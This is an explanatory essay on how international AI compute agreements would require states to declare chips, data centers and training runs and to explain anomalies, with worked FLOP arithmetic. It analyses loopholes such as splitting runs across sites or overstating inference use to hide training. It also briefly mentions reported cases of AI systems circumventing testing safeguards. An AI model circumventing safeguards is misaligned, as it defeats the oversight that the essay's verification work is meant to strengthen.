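# Declarations and the Duty to Explain Anomalies in International AI Compute Agreements

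## Background: compute agreements, declarations and burdens of proof

An AI compute agreement is a proposed kind of treaty in which states would limit the large-scale computing power ("compute") behind advanced artificial intelligence, or at least open it to outside checks. The parties would report their specialised AI chips, the buildings that house them and the largest jobs the chips run. They would also have to explain any mismatch between those reports and other evidence. No such agreement is in force, but there are a handful of detailed proposals, some recent diplomacy on related questions, and a long record from treaties on nuclear material, chemical weapons and missiles.

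### What such an agreement would limit

An AI chip is a processor that performs many of an AI model's calculations at once. Because chips differ in speed, proposals usually measure a mixed stock in "H100-equivalents", where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A data center houses the chips and supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another.

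The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computing, much as kilometres measure a journey, while a chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second. The two connect through simple multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed perform 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) in about 23 days, and ten thousand take less than two and a half days. The number of chips a state has limits how much it could have computed in a given month, while the operation count measures how much it actually computed.

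That work is broadly of two kinds, training and inference. Training is computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. One such computation is called a training run. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer questions or write code. The same chips can do both, which makes it hard to restrict one without restricting the other.

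The most restrictive of the main proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to end in human extinction unless governments stop its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds are guesses. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they set the thresholds low. The upper limit is below the compute used to train some models that companies had already released by 2025. By the estimates they cite, the Chinese model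 DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

Compute agreements count chips and operations, although the worry is about what AI systems can do, mostly because hardware is the part that outsiders can see. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier development (work on the most capable models) needs thousands of them, and that they come from a concentrated supply chain. Large clusters also draw enough electricity to give investigators another lead. A better training algorithm is harder to detect because it can be stored in a file on a laptop.

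Any FLOP limit becomes looser over time, even if no one changes it, because improving algorithms and training data let the same amount of compute produce a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose letting the parties revise the thresholds and also restricting certain AI research. Inspectors would police the research restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers. The restricted research is much harder to describe in a declaration than a stock of chips.

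A compute agreement need not be a cap at all. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider a broader family of rules, for instance that states allow wide deployment of a powerful model only after tests of its dangers. Whatever the rule, they argue, much of the checking is the same, because inspectors have to establish which models, data and code ran on the chips. They confine themselves to uses of thousands of chips over several months, and they propose six largely independent layers of verification:

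- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that record physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

A report from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also examines how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. On the legal side, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

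Baker and colleagues caution that proof of compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule makes anyone safer. They also expect a determined state to be able to get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research on them has made substantial progress, whereas the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. If they are right, an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on what states report about themselves and how well they answer questions about it.

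### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

When Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025, they wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist. Diplomacy since then has produced a dialogue, plans for a hotline and several statements of principle. None of these limits compute or obliges a state to report it.

The United States and China have made the most progress on dialogue. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks on what the White House now calls "super intelligence" and to open a channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report to the other. A declaration system would have to settle both questions. By November, plans for the dialogue included sharing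 methods for testing AI systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same remarks, Bessent defended American limits on the chips Chinese companies may buy and those they may rent in data centers abroad. For now, the United States tries to restrain Chinese compute through its own export rules, and China has no reciprocal right to ask how American companies use theirs.

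Other governments have asked for more. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed an appeal for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The appeal's text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases of AI systems circumventing testing safeguards. An oversight body could in principle receive compute declarations. But The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported that the two countries that matter most did not join the appeal.

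In the newest initiative, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends. The guardrails on reporting and independent checks are the closest to declaration and inspection, but they cover how developers handle risk, and none of the four would require states to count their chips.

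The Compact is still a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates AI models, is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi also expect to meet. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government puts this effort ahead of a domestic AI law. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, supports using the G20 presidency but warns that Britain needs the United States and China on board. That seems right, and their participation is close to essential for a compute agreement, since Scher and colleagues place most frontier development in those two countries.

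### Declarations, anomalies and the duty to explain

A declaration is a state's formal statement of what it holds and does. It goes to the other parties or to an international inspectorate, the body that also asks questions and sends inspectors. The parties would have to negotiate how large a chip stock or training run must be before a state has to declare it. The MIRI draft would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

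Suppose a state declares one data center with 8,000 H100s, but the manufacturer's sales records show deliveries of 10,000 to that state. The missing 2,000 are an anomaly, which is a mismatch within a declaration, or between the declaration and other evidence, that has not yet been explained. Calling it an anomaly does not accuse the state of anything, since the chips may be in a warehouse awaiting installation, or the buyer may have returned them as faulty. They may also be running in a building the inspectorate does not know about, where at half their peak speed they could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days.

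Inspectors test a declaration for correctness and completeness. It is correct if what the state declared is true, and complete if the state declared everything it had to. The declaration in the example is incorrect if the declared building holds 10,000 chips, and it is also incomplete if the other 2,000 are at a second site that the state should have listed. Baker and colleagues divide verification along similar lines. Inspectors must confirm that declared uses of compute comply with the rules and establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centers or hidden ones.

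Showing that a declaration is complete is much harder than showing that it is correct. An inspector can count the chips in a declared building, but no state can prove that it has no other buildings. The most it can do is account for every chip that others know it received.

An inspectorate that finds an anomaly can send a clarification request, a formal question with a deadline. The duty to explain is the state's obligation to answer that request with verifiable information. Replying that "the chips were defective" does not discharge the duty, but providing serial numbers and a return invoice that the manufacturer can confirm might. Such detailed answers can expose commercial or military secrets, and both Scher and colleagues and Baker and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the dangers of verification. A state that withholds information may therefore be hiding a violation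 or protecting something the agreement was never meant to cover.

### Who must prove what

The term "burden of proof" covers two burdens that lawyers distinguish. One is the burden of production, the duty to bring forward evidence on a point. For example, a consultant might deduct $4,000 for a trip to Lisbon and have the tax office question it. The consultant must then produce some evidence, such as tickets, a hotel bill or a client's email. A consultant who has none loses the deduction immediately.

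The consultant's papers may not settle the question. They might show, for example, a single client meeting during a nine-day stay. The party that bears the burden of persuasion then loses if the point remains unproved at the end. In an ordinary American tax dispute, the taxpayer generally bears this burden, but if the tax office alleges fraud, it must prove the fraud.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, whichever side carries the burden. The consultant would normally need to show that the trip was more likely than not a business expense, while an allegation of fraud requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard.

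In the case of the 2,000 chips, the duty to explain is a burden of production, which obliges the state to provide records or access. That duty alone does not settle what happens if the records are genuine but inconclusive, for example if the invoice exists but the manufacturer has since gone bankrupt. A treaty could then count the doubt against the state or require the inspectorate to prove a violation. An inspectorate that bears this burden of persuasion may never establish a breach if the standard of proof is high and its instruments are weak. If states bear the burden instead, honest ones will sometimes fail to meet it, because records go missing everywhere.

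Outright refusal to answer is a simpler case, and Baker and colleagues mention two ways to treat it. The parties could presume that a refusal indicates a substantive violation, which Baker and colleagues say happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or they could define refusal as a separate procedural violation. The presumption would treat silence as evidence about the chips, while the procedural rule would put the state in breach without settling where the chips are. The legal rules that would govern this choice in an agreement between states differ from those of a tax court.

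A compute agreement would operate as a repeating sequence. A state declares its chips, sites and large training runs. The inspectorate compares the declaration with its other information and asks the state to explain anything that does not fit. Once the state answers, someone must judge whether the answer is good enough, and the parties must act on that judgment by closing the matter or taking it further.

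## What states would have to declare

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues proposes what states should declare about their chips, data centers and training runs. It is the most useful of such proposals to examine in detail because it uses treaty language, with definitions, deadlines and provisional numbers.

### Chips

States would have to declare each "covered chip cluster" rather than every chip. Article II of the draft defines a covered chip cluster as a set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which means more than 15,824 trillion 16-bit operations per second or more than 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit covers some sets of chips that the speed limit would miss. Nvidia's H200, for example, is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s form a covered cluster. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make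 it harder to split a prohibited training run among many small sets of chips.

Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the connections between servers total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a job together. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed that speed by accident. A covered cluster must have more than 16 H100 chips, so three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify but two would not.

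Each state would send a register of its covered clusters to the draft's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, within 120 days after the agreement takes effect. For each cluster, the register would list the location, the type and number of chips, serial numbers or other identifiers where they exist, and the connections between the chips. The state would send an updated register at least every 90 days. Between updates, it would give the inspectorate 14 days' notice before moving chips, at home or abroad, and wait for its approval. In an emergency, the state could move them first and report as soon as practicable.

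Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the inspectorate certified their destruction, and no state could destroy chips unsupervised. Take the state that declared 8,000 H100s when the manufacturer had delivered 10,000. If the buyer had returned the missing 2,000 as faulty, the state should have given two weeks' notice of the shipment, and if the buyer had scrapped them, there should be a destruction certificate. An honest state would therefore already have most of the evidence it needed when asked to explain the gap.

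The notice rule is drafted too broadly. Article V applies it to any planned transfer of AI chips, however few, and the draft defines AI chips to include graphics processors in general. Under a literal reading, selling a single graphics card might need international approval. Scher and colleagues plainly do not intend this, because in their commentary they reject registering every loose chip, and they leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. Until someone writes that annex, ordinary sales could put a state in breach thousands of times a day, even if it hides nothing.

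### Data centers

States would have to declare data centers that hold covered clusters. Every such cluster would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection, and the 120-day deadline covers moving the chips as well as filing the paperwork. Large data centers could keep their current locations and owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests that inspectors be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Under the draft, states should also avoid spreading their chips over more sites than the inspectorate can monitor.

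A single deadline for sites of every size is ambitious, and Scher and colleagues discuss a staged alternative. States would declare and centralise data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This order would put the sites that outsiders can most easily check first. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of where enforcement fails, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can usually find a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility of 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a facility of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

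The draft's threshold of 16 is roughly 600 times lower than the size that outsiders can find with some reliability. Between those sizes, a complete register depends mostly on how well a state searches its own territory, through compulsory reporting, sales records and interviews with technicians, while foreign inspectors observe. Staging would give that search more time, but Scher and colleagues note that it would also give a dishonest state more time to hide chips.

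States could also declare much less. In an appendix on how states might build up to the full agreement, Scher and colleagues imagine the United States and China exchanging confidential disclosures once a year. These would cover the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the locations and capacities of data centers. Other countries could volunteer the number of data centers and large models they have above agreed sizes. The two governments could notice a missing data center from these disclosures, but without serial numbers they would be unlikely to notice a missing rack of chips.

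### Training runs

Article II defines a training run to include both pre-training, the first large-scale training of a model, and post-training, the adjustments that follow. The draft sets an approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but for models that already exist when the agreement starts, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them openly. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people using these models but still feasible to stop large modifications to them.

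A common rule of thumb for language models gives a sense of these sizes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data

Training a model with one billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens takes 10²² FLOP, and training one with eight billion parameters on about 21 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP.

The state would report a training run before it starts, supplying all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. There is no fixed notice period, but American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would both have to approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes this review as a way to catch forbidden research, since a novel training method in the code would be evidence of it. The inspectorate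 would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would report each one when making it.

The run report is far more intrusive than the chip register. The register lists quantities and addresses, whereas the run report exposes code and training data, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. The draft tries to limit this exposure. Inspectors would read the material on site or through approved secure systems, every access would be logged, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. A developer could still reasonably worry that inspectors would remember what they read.

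The thresholds for chips and for training fit together through a calculation. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. If 16 of them run at half that peak, then:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

The draft counts either a run's actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. The largest set of chips that can go undeclared could therefore complete a run that needs approval in about a week, but would need two years to complete one large enough to be banned. Scher and colleagues consider the one-week figure tolerable and think two years is slow enough to make a banned run somewhat impractical.

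Scher and colleagues' case is weaker for the 10²³ limit on further training of existing models. The same 16 chips reach it in 73 days, which is less than the time between register updates. Someone could therefore exceed the limit without owning enough chips to appear in a declaration. Algorithmic progress would make this problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If their proposed research restrictions failed to slow that trend, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five within a year to give the same protection.

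### Where other proposals differ

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements and found that only four specify compute thresholds. The four are the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table gives their figures, with speeds converted to H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. "Regulated" means monitored in the MIRI draft and licensed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

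| Proposal | Training regulated above | Training banned above | Computing capacity regulated above | Computing capacity banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

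The size at which training runs would be banned differs between proposals by a factor of a thousand. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would have states start licensing runs at ten times the size at which the MIRI draft would ban them.

The other four works concentrate on methods of verification and leave the numbers to negotiators, but they still disagree about how small an activity a state should have to declare. Baker and colleagues chose a scope of thousands of chips over several months in order to spare smaller work. Two thousand H100s running for two months at half their 16-bit peak would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require reports. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the more pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train a large model across many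 distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. The rules would then have to cover small data centers as well.

This disagreement is mostly about how much efficiency training loses when it is spread over distant sites. If the loss is large, an agreement can ignore small sites and spare their owners the paperwork, but if it is small, a threshold of thousands of chips per site will miss the runs that matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that an agreement would change behaviour. Developers currently prefer a few large data centers, but anyone secretly breaking a ban would have reason to spread the work out, so sites of around 5,000 chips, and perhaps much smaller ones, might need monitoring. Baker and colleagues partly accept the point, since they too want assurance that nobody has a large, decentralised collection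 of hidden chips.

Researchers also disagree about whether to start from the chips or the buildings. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips, partly because few companies can make them and partly because covert data centers may be hard to find. States would report their chips, inspectors would count them, and cameras or features in the chips would then show whether any had moved. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, instead organise their methods around two violations, unauthorised data centers and unauthorised training runs. They assume the state is trying to hide something, and several of their ten methods, such as satellite images and customs data, work without its cooperation.

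Even so, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count, seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chips and their locations, while five include reports on how much compute people use. The proposals by Wasil and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues are among those with a registry but no usage reports. Baker and colleagues want both, and would prefer operators to report through technology that keeps models, data and code confidential.

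### What developers already report to governments

Some AI companies already have to report their training compute to a regulator. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which requires the provider to test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and supply the estimated compute and the method of calculation.

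The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and uses the formal powers only when those discussions don't settle the matter. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must also document certain information for the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

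These duties concern models and the companies that provide them, so they do not produce an inventory of chips or data centers. The EU's notification threshold is ten times the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times what the MIRI draft would allow for further training of an existing model.

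The United States came closer to a declaration of hardware under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It called for companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the location and total computing power of clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The choice of compute threshold can determine whether academic research is regulated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to decide which models count as general-purpose at all. The consultation draft had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure because several of its examples below 10²³ were research models from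 universities and nonprofits, which it did not want to regulate. The MIRI draft sets its reporting threshold at 10²² FLOP, so some academic groups would probably have to wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve their experiments.

Thresholds also become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, though experts and EU governments had urged it to. Article 51 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary. If a single regulator with this duty finds it difficult to update a threshold, rival governments that need each other's consent will probably find it harder.

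### Hard cases

Under the MIRI draft, whether chips form a covered cluster depends on where they are and how they connect, regardless of who owns them. A company with 12 H100s in each of ten offices, connected by the ordinary internet, therefore has 120 chips but no covered cluster. If it sets all ten offices to work on one job, the 120 chips may become a covered cluster even though no chips or cables have moved. Conversely, two unrelated tenants with 12 chips each in the same building have 24 in one place, so the state may have to declare a cluster that neither tenant knows about.

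The draft forbids states to break up a cluster or rotate chips among sites to stay below the limit. To apply that rule, inspectors would have to establish why someone arranged the chips as they did. Declaring each owner's total holdings would avoid some of this difficulty, and outsiders may find ownership easier to check than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15% of the chips.

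The FLOP limits apply to a whole training run, even one split across several sites. Five data centers that each contribute 3 × 10²³ FLOP to one model would therefore break the ban with a combined 1.5 × 10²⁴, though each site's total would look like a permissible run. Inspectors could add up the contributions only if every site reported which run it was working on, and the draft has no field for this. Its approval procedure refers to inspectors at "the training facility", which seems to assume a single site. Scher and colleagues hope to keep such cases rare by restricting research on distributed training.

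Training and inference are hard to separate in reinforcement learning, a method that now accounts for much of post-training. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to favour what worked. The attempts are inference, and only the adjustments change the model. If the attempts take 4 × 10²² FLOP and the adjustments 8 × 10²¹, the run exceeds the 10²² reporting threshold only if the attempts count. The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run but does not specify whether the attempts count towards the total. The EU rules suggest the wider count, since their definition of training compute includes the generation of synthetic data as well as pre-training and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

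It is also unclear how to count compute when a developer trains the same model repeatedly. The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used to train a model, but the MIRI draft sets its limit for each post-training run. Because the draft gives no rule for adding successive runs together, two governments could disagree in good faith about whether ten small runs count as a large one.

When a company rents chips abroad, more than one state has something to declare. If a German company trained a model in a Malaysian data center and both countries had joined the agreement, Malaysia would register the chips located in its jurisdiction, and Germany would report the run because the company is in its own. Malaysia might also have to report the run if the data center's operator counts as conducting it too. The inspectorate could receive two reports of the same run, or none if each government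 left the reporting to the other.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes between checks on where chips are, who buys or has access to them, and what they do. The MIRI register has a field for location but none for the customer. Adding a customer field would let the inspectorate match the German report to the Malaysian chips. This would be politically sensitive, given Washington's limits on Chinese rentals abroad.

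Military and intelligence sites are probably the hardest case to negotiate. The MIRI draft includes them in the register but would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. Scher and colleagues expect that some agencies will not want any monitoring and that other states may resent the special treatment. Harack and colleagues assume that future treaties may have to cover very sensitive uses of AI, and design their methods to be compatible with secrecy. Exempting these sites would be simpler, but it would leave a gap where the parties trust each other least.

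Even an address can be secret if other governments do not know the site exists. The 1991 START I treaty is a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and diagrams of their missile sites under a separate classified agreement, but satellites could often see those weapons anyway. A server room inside an intelligence headquarters is much less visible, and a government will be tempted to leave it out of its declaration.

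### Vague definitions and broad ones

A vague definition gives a state an innocent explanation for leaving something out of its declaration. The MIRI draft's definition of AI chips may extend to hardware made for other purposes that people can "effectively" repurpose for AI. A government that omitted 500 gaming cards could reply that it did not think the cards could be effectively repurposed. The inspectorate would then have to argue over what "effectively" means, and the cards might be training a model in the meantime.

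Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no bright line between AI chips and other chips. They would therefore monitor any hardware capable of training or running AI once a set of it exceeds a threshold of total capacity. A state could then no longer excuse an omission by saying the hardware wasn't AI chips, but the rule would cover considerably more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, the size that holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents. For sites a hundredth of that size, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Many of them contain no AI chips, but someone would have to check them to establish that. If one site in a hundred produced an honest mistake, the higher threshold would yield between 3 and 13 mistakes and the lower one between 100 and 300. The MIRI threshold is about a sixth of the lower one.

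Frequent innocent mistakes in declarations waste the inspectorate's time. They also help a state that is cheating, because an omitted cluster looks less suspicious when hundreds of other declarations contain similar errors.

As a compromise, the European Commission treats its threshold of 10²³ FLOP as only an indication, with exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is exempt from the rules if it can do nothing else, while an unusually capable model below the threshold can be covered. This is reasonable for a regulator whose interpretations companies can challenge before the EU's Court of Justice. Rival governments would have no such court, so each exception would give them something else to dispute.

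It seems better for a treaty to base the duty to declare on things an inspector can count or measure, such as chips, memory and connection speed, and to leave matters of judgment to the later decision about what a state may do with the declared hardware. States could then declare doubtful cases with little risk, since listing a cluster would not be an admission of wrongdoing, although this will not satisfy a government that wants to hide the site itself. Worked examples would also help, and the MIRI draft already names several server models that qualify as covered clusters. Training runs are less suited to this approach. An inspector can count the chips in a reinforcement-learning cluster, but the size of the run depends on how much of the chips' work was training, which the inspector can't determine without the operator's account of what they were doing.

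## Declaring what the compute was used for

The 8,000 H100s in the earlier example could spend three months answering customers' questions, or they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days at half their 16-bit peak speed. Their entry in the chip register would be the same in either case. The MIRI draft lets companies keep serving existing models but bans larger training runs, so an inspector cannot tell whether the state has complied just by counting its chips correctly.

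A chip count is enough if an agreement only caps how much computing power someone may own. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors then need no information about use and only have to make sure that nobody has undeclared clusters. Most other rules require a purpose-based declaration, which covers what the computing was for as well as how much there was.

### A workable list of uses

Article IV of the MIRI draft demands detailed records for training runs above its reporting threshold. To account for a whole cluster, a state would have to declare everything else the chips did as well. A workable list might have seven entries:

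| Use | What the state would declare | Record that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | model, dates, total FLOP | code, training data and copies of the model saved along the way |
| Post-training | starting model, method, FLOP for this run and for all earlier ones | the same, plus the model before and after |
| Inference | model served, number of tokens processed | request logs or a sample of them, billing records |
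| Experiments | purpose, number of trials, combined FLOP | job logs and code for each trial |
| Synthetic data | model that generated the data, number of tokens, model that will train on them | the dataset itself |
| Non-AI work | type of program, customer, hours | job logs, and code that an inspector can read or re-run |
| Idle time and repairs | hours | power readings, fault reports |

Developers would be tempted to declare too much of their compute use as "experiments". They often train many small versions of a model to find the best settings. Under the MIRI draft, a large-scale search of this kind counts as a training run if it updates parameters, so a state could not avoid the reporting threshold by declaring the search as 500 separate trials.

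Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the data center keeps a register of its chips' activities and inspectors check the entries, for example by re-running parts of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. Non-AI work is harder to check this way. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could move it to ordinary processors, or that inspectors could examine the code directly when it isn't sensitive.

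### The general purpose criterion

The negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make some inks and mustard gas. Article II of the Convention defines every toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the Convention does not prohibit, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is known as the general purpose criterion.

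Suppose an ink manufacturer uses two tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. A stock of two tonnes fits that purpose, but 200 tonnes is too much, even if the owner says it is all for ink. A flask of the nerve agent sarin would fail the criterion because of its type, since no ink contains it. Because inspectors cannot observe intentions, the criterion lets them check whether the type and quantity of a chemical fit its stated purpose. If they do not fit, other states can ask for clarification. The criterion also covers chemicals invented after 1993.

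For compute, the nearest equivalent of a chemical's type is the way the chips are connected. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips running a model for users mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. An inspector could reasonably accept such a group as inference hardware, although it could still be used for training. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 128 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's reporting threshold in under two days and the threshold for its ban in about six months.

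The quantity test is harder to apply. Suppose the operator of the 8,000 H100s declares that, over 90 days, they served a model with 70 billion parameters and processed 60 trillion tokens. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so the declared work is:

60 × 10¹² tokens × 2 × 70 × 10⁹ parameters = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Baker and colleagues give a formula for converting declared work into chip-hours (one chip active for one hour):

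chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour. If the chips achieved 15% of that rate, the declared work accounts for 15.7 million of the site's 17.3 million chip-hours, or 91%. The remaining 1.55 million chip-hours could easily be repairs and low overnight demand, but at half of peak speed they are also enough for 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times the size of a banned run. The operator would have to account for about 97% of the site's chip-hours to rule out even one banned run.

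The 15% is also only the operator's claim. Baker and colleagues report that chips achieve anything from under 1% to around 90% of their peak, depending on the work and the software. If the operator actually served its customers at 30%, it needed only 7.9 million of the chip-hours it attributed to inference, and could have used the other 7.9 million for a training run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors could guard against this by assuming that every operator is efficient, but then honest operators with slow software would be unable to explain all their chip-hours.

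A quantity test would catch gross mismatches, such as 8,000 chips declared for a service with a few hundred users, but it would miss a banned run that used 3% of a busy cluster's compute for the quarter. Chemical inspectors can also weigh what is left in the warehouse, whereas nobody can measure a chip-hour after it has been used.

### When the purpose is unknown

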